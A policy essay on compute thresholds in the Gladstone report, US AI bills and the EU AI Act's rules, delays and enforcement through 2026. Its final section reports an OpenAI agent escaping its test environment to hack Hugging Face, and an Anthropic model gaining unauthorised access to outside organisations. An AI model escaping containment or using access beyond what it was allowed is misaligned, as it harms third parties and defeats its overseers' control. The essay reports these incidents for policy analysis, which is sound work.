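The central principle is the "breakout timeline", which Harris and colleagues define as the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that matches the current state of the art. The regulator decides how much warning it wants and limits computing power accordingly. In their example, the regulator wants 18 months of warning before an actor could match GPT-4.

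Eighteen months is about 4.7×10^7 seconds, so a cluster must average about 4.4×10^17 operations a second to perform 2.1×10^25 operations in that time. An H100 chip can manage nearly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that, or 4×10^14, in a real training run. A regulator who wants 18 months' warning therefore has to keep anyone without a licence from assembling more than roughly 1,100 H100s. The Gladstone report used worst-case assumptions about the actor's skill, which would push the number lower.

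Better algorithms change this calculation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After one year of progress at that rate, the same 1,100 chips could match GPT-4 in three months. Between March 2024 and December 2026 the gain would be about 140-fold, which would cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 to around 1.5×10^23 FLOP and the time to four days. To keep the time at 18 months, the regulator would have to restrict clusters of more than eight chips, the number in a single server.

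According to Time, the Gladstone report said that continued progress in algorithms could make it impractical to contain advanced AI by controlling compute, and suggested that the new agency might block the publication of research that makes training more efficient. The report conceded that this might hurt American companies and prove unworkable.

### Do compute thresholds still work?

The best evidence against fixed compute thresholds now comes from Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These models would therefore have fallen below both the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, had it survived, and the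 10^26 that Mowshowitz thought realistic for Tier 3. His ban at 10^27 would not have applied to them either.

This makes Gladstone's low thresholds look less strange than they did in 2024. A reader of Mowshowitz's review argued at the time that governments rarely tighten such thresholds later, so a threshold meant to cover dangerous future models has to look absurdly low when it is set. But a low threshold also covers more harmless models every year. By the estimate above, a model no better than GPT-4 would now fall near the bottom of Tier 2, while a ban at 10^25 would still forbid GPT-4 itself.

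Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a state-of-the-art model takes 10^26 operations to train, an outsider with the same algorithms and 1,100 H100s would need about seven years to match it. Limits on chips can therefore keep outsiders well behind the leaders, though they can't keep any particular level of ability out of reach for long.

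Gladstone's example also included a partial remedy. A Tier 2 model that scored 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, would move up to Tier 3 however little compute it had used. Testing ability directly avoids the efficiency problem but brings back the problem of cheating. Time noted that the authors had warned that developers can easily manipulate such tests. Compute works better as a way to choose which models to examine closely than as a fixed legal limit.

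### How much of it happened?

Greg Allen, a policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Time that the proposed ban was "extremely unlikely to be adopted" without an outside shock. The White House responded to the report by praising its own executive order. Beall had by then left Gladstone to start a political action committee that aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. Congress did not pass the kind of law Gladstone wanted.

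The next administration wrote an action plan in July 2025 with a very different aim. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the plan's judgement that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, whereas Gladstone had treated racing as a cause of the danger. Federal agencies have since evaluated models and issued new standards, which overlaps with Gladstone's less controversial second and third lines, but the licensing agency Gladstone proposed does not exist. The plan is mostly addressed to the government itself, not to private companies, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

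Some members of Congress now want a similar system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Gladstone's licences, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Gladstone also proposed requiring approval before training one, which matters if the danger is that a system escapes control inside the lab.

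Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, much as Gladstone's fourth line of effort proposed new liability rules. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and it has one Republican backer so far.

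## What did the European Parliament adopt, and how has the law fared?

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act bans some uses of AI, regulates others according to the harm they could do, and places separate duties on companies that develop the most capable models. Mowshowitz doubted that its backers had understood the danger of losing control of AI. The Act does more to address that danger than he acknowledged, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the relevant part since August 2026. But the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which make up much of the Act, so they do not yet apply.

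### Could one country have stopped it?

No country had a veto over the Act, though Mowshowitz remarked that country vetoes were the real obstacle to it, not the vote in Parliament. The Council of the EU, where the national governments vote, decides on laws of this kind by qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must be in favour. Blocking a law takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population.

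He was right that the governments were a bigger threat to the Act than Parliament. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more state to block the law. Parliament and the Council still struck a deal that December, after a final session that took 37 hours according to Agence Europe (2024) and 38 according to Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge. Some governments kept voicing concerns until days before the member states voted (IoT World Today, *Lawmaker Behind EU AI Act Says Quantum Equivalent Unlikely*), but the ambassadors of all 27 approved the text on 2 February 2024.

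So the obstacle Mowshowitz meant had largely disappeared six weeks before he wrote. The Council formally adopted the Act on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### How the Act works

The EU AI Act, officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), mostly regulates how people use AI, and it bans a few uses outright. Nobody may score citizens on their social behaviour, scrape faces from the internet to build a recognition database, or predict that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions. Police may use live facial recognition only with specific authorisation and in narrow cases, such as searching for a missing person. Breaking these bans can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

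The law allows high-risk AI systems under certain conditions. They include safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, and systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, these systems must assess and reduce risks, keep logs, be accurate and allow human oversight. People can demand an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that affects their rights.

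For many other systems, the main duty is disclosure. A chatbot's maker must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Most uses of AI carry no new duties. Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, put the low-risk share at 80%.

The rules for general-purpose models came later, and Breton credited Parliament with adding them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer must document the model, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

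Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

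Article 55 then requires the developer to do four things:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers

Gladstone's example also set a threshold at 10^25, but training above it would have been illegal. In the EU, a developer above that threshold doesn't need a licence.

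### GPT-4 as an example

If OpenAI first released GPT-4 in Europe today, it would have to notify the Commission and take on both the basic and the systemic-risk duties, because Epoch AI estimates that the model's training compute was about twice the threshold.

Companies using GPT-4 would have their own duties. A shop that built a customer-service chatbot on it would have to make sure customers knew they were talking to a machine. A bank that used it to decide who gets a loan would be running a high-risk system. An employer that used it to judge from video whether staff were angry would break the law, unless it had a medical or safety reason.

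Inflection's model from the week of AI #55 would fall slightly below the threshold, so the presumption would not apply to it. If its performance really did approach GPT-4's, the Commission could still designate it, but would have to justify doing so.

According to EUbusiness, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This gives OpenAI more time for GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

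### The speech about "existential questions"

Mowshowitz based most of his reaction on a speech by Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian member who had steered the Act through Parliament with the Italian Brando Benifei. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) records the speech in the debate on 12 March, the day before the vote. Tudorache said the Act had forever attached Europe's fundamental values to the concept of AI, and had nudged the technology in a direction where humans control it. Mowshowitz was glad somebody had raised the problem of control, but added, "unfortunately I have partially read the bill". He despaired of any society that could seriously make such a claim about this law. He also disliked Tudorache's wish to export the European model, which he took as another sign that the EU thinks it can tell everybody else what to do.

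Near the end, Tudorache said that AGI, an AI more intelligent than people, would open up infinite possibilities but also raise ethical, moral "and yes, even existential questions". One reader, Henri Thunberg, gave only a 25% chance that "existential" meant something like extinction rather than questions about what it means to be human. Mowshowitz thought that was about right. He argued that Tudorache wouldn't have chosen that wording, or claimed that the Act would centrally address the problem, if he understood how big AGI would be.

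Tudorache only called the Act "a first answer" to those questions and a starting point, and said that governance had to be ready for much larger leaps in the technology. He also knew the argument about extinction. In April 2023, he and other members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the Act replied to an open letter calling for a six-month pause and warning about losing control of civilisation. They shared some of its concerns, disagreed with its more alarmist statements, and called for additional rules for very powerful AI. So 25% looks too low, though he plainly didn't share Mowshowitz's view of how likely the worst outcome is.

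### What the law does about loss of control

The Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks that deserve attention. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The preamble creates no duties, but it guides how regulators and courts read the articles, including Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

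The details are in a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants began work on it in September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company must decide beforehand how much risk it would accept, test the model against that standard, and report the results to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

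This is much more than Mowshowitz expected, but each company still writes its own standard for acceptable risk, a weakness he would recognise from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the law, though, a regulator can demand the evidence and impose a fine.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that refuse must still meet their duties under the Act. The AI Office expects a company that hasn't signed to address the same topics in another way, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies in the EU.

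The Act's supporters also made arguments that went beyond controlling advanced AI. DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) quotes Roberta Metsola, the president of Parliament, as saying the Act would let Europe lead in innovation based on democratic values. Breton stressed that the Act regulates only where there is a risk, and that it can be enforced, unlike the many voluntary frameworks elsewhere.

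Critics on the left and right attacked the AI Act in the debate. Axel Voss, a German conservative, thought it would suit a leading AI nation but that Europe was not one, and he warned the EU against becoming the world's parking-ticket office. Sandra Pereira, from the Left group, objected that a long list of exceptions legitimized harmful practices.

Breton's point about enforcement is the strongest of these arguments, since the American commitments of the time depended on the companies' goodwill. However, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act as a shift from reacting to technology to governing it in advance, but questions whether the EU can enforce it and whether the Act will keep up with technology.

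### Who works at the AI Office?

Enforcing the law requires people who understand the models, and in March 2024 the new AI Office was advertising for them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that its technical staff would earn €3,877 to €4,387 a month (about $4,242 to $4,800), while most technology companies paid interns over $8,000. Clark acknowledged that allowances might raise the salary, and someone else claimed the figure was after tax. Mowshowitz thought that would help, but that governments would still have to pay more to keep talented people. The office would supervise Clark's company, but he was asking for a more capable regulator, which makes his complaint more credible.

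The office has since grown to 140 people, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave the figures to a member of Parliament who had asked, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Forty is a respectable number for a public body, but it is little more than one safety specialist for each of the more than 30 companies that received the office's first formal questions. When EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, they wrote into the preamble that the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

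### What the EU postponed

The EU adopted those amendments, known as the digital omnibus on AI, because preparations for the Act were late. The Act was due to cover high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The EU then separated the AI amendments from a larger package so that they would take effect before the deadline, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, shortly before the deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

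The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable as follows.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content |
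| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the original bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models apply, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet. The bank in the GPT-4 example has another year before it must meet them. A high-risk system already on the market when those duties start can generally stay there without complying until its design changes significantly.

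Besides loosening the law, the omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans can also cover a general-purpose image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and its maker hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The omnibus also widened the AI Office's sole authority over products built on a model from the same corporate group.

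### The first use of the new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to over 30 developers and covered security and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies to complain about other companies' models that they build on.

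The law faced a harder test that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to get their advanced models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information, which Euronews linked to the two incidents. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Requests for information are the mildest of the Commission's powers and the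 only one it is known to have used on these companies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents began as tests. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into real organisations. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption covers them, the Act will barely apply to a model that escapes control before its release.
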